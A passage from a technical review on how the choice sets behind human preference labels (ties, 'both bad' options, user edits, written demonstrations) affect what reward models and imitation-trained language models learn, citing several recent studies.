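After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Inconsistencies of this kind accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes. In simulations where each model had a single score, chance alone produced an average of 2.5% (p = 0.008).

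This is fairly good evidence against a single score per model, but weak evidence for limited attention. The votes come from many people and prompts, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them can create the same inconsistencies. The effect is also small, and it was no longer clearly significant when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide, which could help separate close answers from hidden differences. The evidence comes from a task in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Decision time was therefore a better guide to the size of the gap than a single pick, which gave almost no information about it.

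This did not carry over to written answers in *ResponseRank* (2025), which used comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. A reward model that treated response time as a sign of how strongly people preferred an answer performed poorly. This may be partly because long answers take time to read, whatever their quality.

Another approach is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Because choices marked "slightly better" were especially inconsistent, the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better". This removes noise if the excluded answers were close in quality, but if their differences were just hard to see, it also removes the cases where labellers most needed help.

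### Buttons missing from the form

Some comparison forms offer only "A is better" and "B is better", so a labeller who sees no difference still has to pick one. C_H and C_R match as long as developers treat the label only as a choice between those two options. The Bradley–Terry model can still be wrong about how people pick when they have no preference.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated the effect of not letting people declare a tie. They used an older model in which people declare a tie if they can't see a difference, and assumed that these people pick at random when the form doesn't allow ties. The reward model then underestimates every difference in reward but never reverses one.

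The table applies their model to two answers whose true difference is 1, assuming that equally good answers tie half the time.

| How the developers handle ties | Difference the reward model infers |
|---|---|
| Offer a tie button and use a model that includes ties | 1.00 |
| Offer no tie button, so labellers guess | 0.77 |
| Offer a tie button, then discard the ties | 1.47 |

Under some models of ties, discarding them exaggerates the difference between two answers, because the remaining votes come from people who saw a difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which a tie button leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. Under that model, discarding ties is harmless, just as McFadden's result allows a researcher to drop options from the set.

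They also tested how ties affect direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding nearly tied pairs, each still labelled with a winner, made translations and summaries worse. Versions of DPO that treated the pairs as ties avoided this drop in quality. Neither 2024 paper used ties declared by people. Liu and colleagues had language models label the ties, and the DPO experiments identified them from automatic scores.

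*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of real votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy or highly objective questions, but hardly depended on how closely matched the two models were overall. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings made predictions of later votes 0.5–3.0% more accurate in relative terms. A draw can therefore mean that the two answers are equally good even if the models are not.

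Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that developers often treat the answer a labeller chose as desirable, even though, without a "both are bad" button, the choice shows only that it was better than the other answer. In terms of choice sets, these developers include "reject both" in C_R although it wasn't in C_H. The mismatch is B2 if the labeller would have rejected both answers and A2 if they would have kept their choice.

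For example, suppose a labeller values two answers at 2 and 3 units less than having neither, and β is 1. With two buttons, the labeller picks the less bad answer 73% of the time. If a third button lets them reject both, they press it 84% of the time. The two-button form correctly shows which answer is better, but not that the labeller would usually prefer neither.

This matters when a system generates several answers and shows the one with the highest score. If they are all bad, it shows the least bad. Rho and Lee found that such failures more than doubled as the number of answers rose from 1 to 32. They therefore add rejection as an option with a fixed reward of 0:

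P(answer i) = exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(rⱼ)), summed over the answers shown

A positive score now means people are more likely to accept the answer than reject it, so the system can decline to answer if no score is high enough. In an experiment based on film reviews, this reduced failures by 70%.

Offering the button helps only if developers use the votes. Rho and Lee point out that the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had the label "Neither response is valid", but its creators used it only to decide which comparisons to remove. Under the Boltzmann formula, removing them doesn't distort the comparison between the two answers, but it loses information about whether either was good enough.

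The wording of the options also matters. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a tie button and a fourth button for "both bad / cannot judge". An obviously wrong answer is different from one that nobody can check, and the combined button doesn't record which the annotator meant.

People's standard for rejecting answers can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. To separate changes in people from changes in models, they looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes by the same users, so the arrival of harsher users can't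 fully explain the increase.

By contrast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. The data can't show whether people raised their standards or became better at spotting flaws. Either way, a reward model trained on old rejections may accept answers that people would now reject, though it may still rank the answers correctly. The researchers could remove most of the drift in one model's results by measuring how votes on other unchanged models shifted in the same months.

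### What an edit leaves out

When people use a language model to write emails or code, they often edit its drafts, and developers can learn from these edits without paying labellers. This feedback has an implicit choice set. A user might have kept the draft, changed one sentence, rewritten everything, asked for another draft or given up, and the developers have to guess which of these options the user considered.

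Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways of learning from edits. They don't describe them in terms of choice sets, but each one makes a different assumption about the alternatives:

- **Imitate the edited text.** Training makes this text more probable at the expense of all other text, as if the user had turned down everything else they could have written.
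- **Prefer the edited text to the draft.** The only alternative is the draft, which the user saw and could have kept.
- **Treat the amount of editing as a cost.** This doesn't compare the edit with any alternatives. It assumes that drafts needing more changes were worse.

The safest assumption about the choice set is that it contains only the draft and the edit, because both were available to the user. If the edit is the best the user could do, the mismatch is A1. But the pair isn't a random sample of the user's options, so McFadden's concern about how a subset arises applies. Misra and colleagues deal with this by assuming that users would sometimes make the reverse edit, with the odds of each direction set by how good the two texts are. Under that assumption, the pair gives a valid Bradley–Terry comparison.

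They also assume that the user has some chance of turning any draft into the best possible answer. This puts c* in C_H, which rules out the B classes. The assumption is reasonable when the user is adjusting the tone of their own email, but not when they are editing a legal argument they don't fully understand.

The parts of a draft that a user leaves alone are harder to interpret. The user may like a sentence, fail to notice a mistake in it, or decide that fixing it isn't worth the effort. If a better sentence would bring them 1 unit of benefit but take 2 units of effort to write, they are right to leave the old one, but that doesn't mean they would have written it that way. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) used a prompt that asks a language model to infer preferences from the changes users "have made (or not made)". Inferring a preference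 from a change that a user didn't make assumes that they considered making it.

Misra and colleagues study only edits, but retries and abandoned chats raise the same problem. Someone who asks for another answer may dislike the first or be curious. Someone who closes the chat may have what they need or have given up. A system designed on the assumption that they could have stayed to correct it will wrongly count their silence as approval.

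### Answers written by people

Developers also train language models to imitate answers people write from scratch. Training raises the probability of each written answer and, since the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, lowers the probability of the rest. If we interpret this as a claim about choice, it means the writer could have produced any text and preferred this one. If the best answer is beyond the writer's knowledge or skill, C_R contains everything they could have written plus something better. This case resembles B2.

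Reward inference reversed the user's preference in the B2 coffee example, but imitation doesn't usually reverse the writer's, because it involves no inference about what the writer wanted. A robot that imitates the limited coffee user keeps about as much coffee in the cup as the user does, however many demonstrations it sees. A robot that infers a reward from the same demonstrations, while assuming the user could choose any of the five levels, treats the limitation as a preference and ends up emptying every cup.

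Misra and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing this with language models. The researchers used a language model to simulate two kinds of editor with the same hidden style preferences. The thorough editor applied all of them in every edit, while the partial editor applied only some. The researchers then trained a separate model on each editor's work and measured how much the thorough editor had to change each model's answers to 200 new requests. The table gives the amount of editing divided by answer length, so lower is better.

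| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combine both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating the thorough editor nearly halved the changes that summaries needed, while imitating the partial editor hardly helped. The model that imitated the partial editor learned to produce half-finished edits, but it didn't learn to do the opposite of what the editor wanted. The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because it varied a lot across three runs. When a different language model played the editor in the final test, imitating the partial editor helped somewhat more, cutting changes from 0.86 to 0.77, but imitating the thorough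 editor still worked much better.

In the paper's theory, more data may not help because the guarantee for imitation includes an error that collecting more edits doesn't reduce. The error depends on how likely users are to reach the best answer in one edit. Training the model to prefer the edit to the draft avoids this limit because the model learns which direction is better and can go further in that direction than the editor did. But when trained this way on the thorough editor's summaries, the model did worse than with no training, and the researchers report that such models tended to repeat themselves.

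These results don't measure what happens in B2. The editors were simulated, and the partial editor could have satisfied the preferences it left out of each edit. A direct test would need writers who can't produce the best answer and a separate way of finding out what they wanted.

A reward model can again learn a reversed preference if developers turn written answers into comparisons by labelling each one as better than the model's own answer to the same prompt, without asking anyone to compare the two. This works while people write better answers than the model. Once the model's answer is better than any the writer could have produced, C_R contains that answer and the written one, but leaves out everything else the writer could have written. The mismatch is then B3, with c_H the worst option in C_R, and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher. Edits avoid this problem because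 the user could have kept the model's draft. Showing both answers to a labeller also avoids it, provided the labeller can tell which is better.
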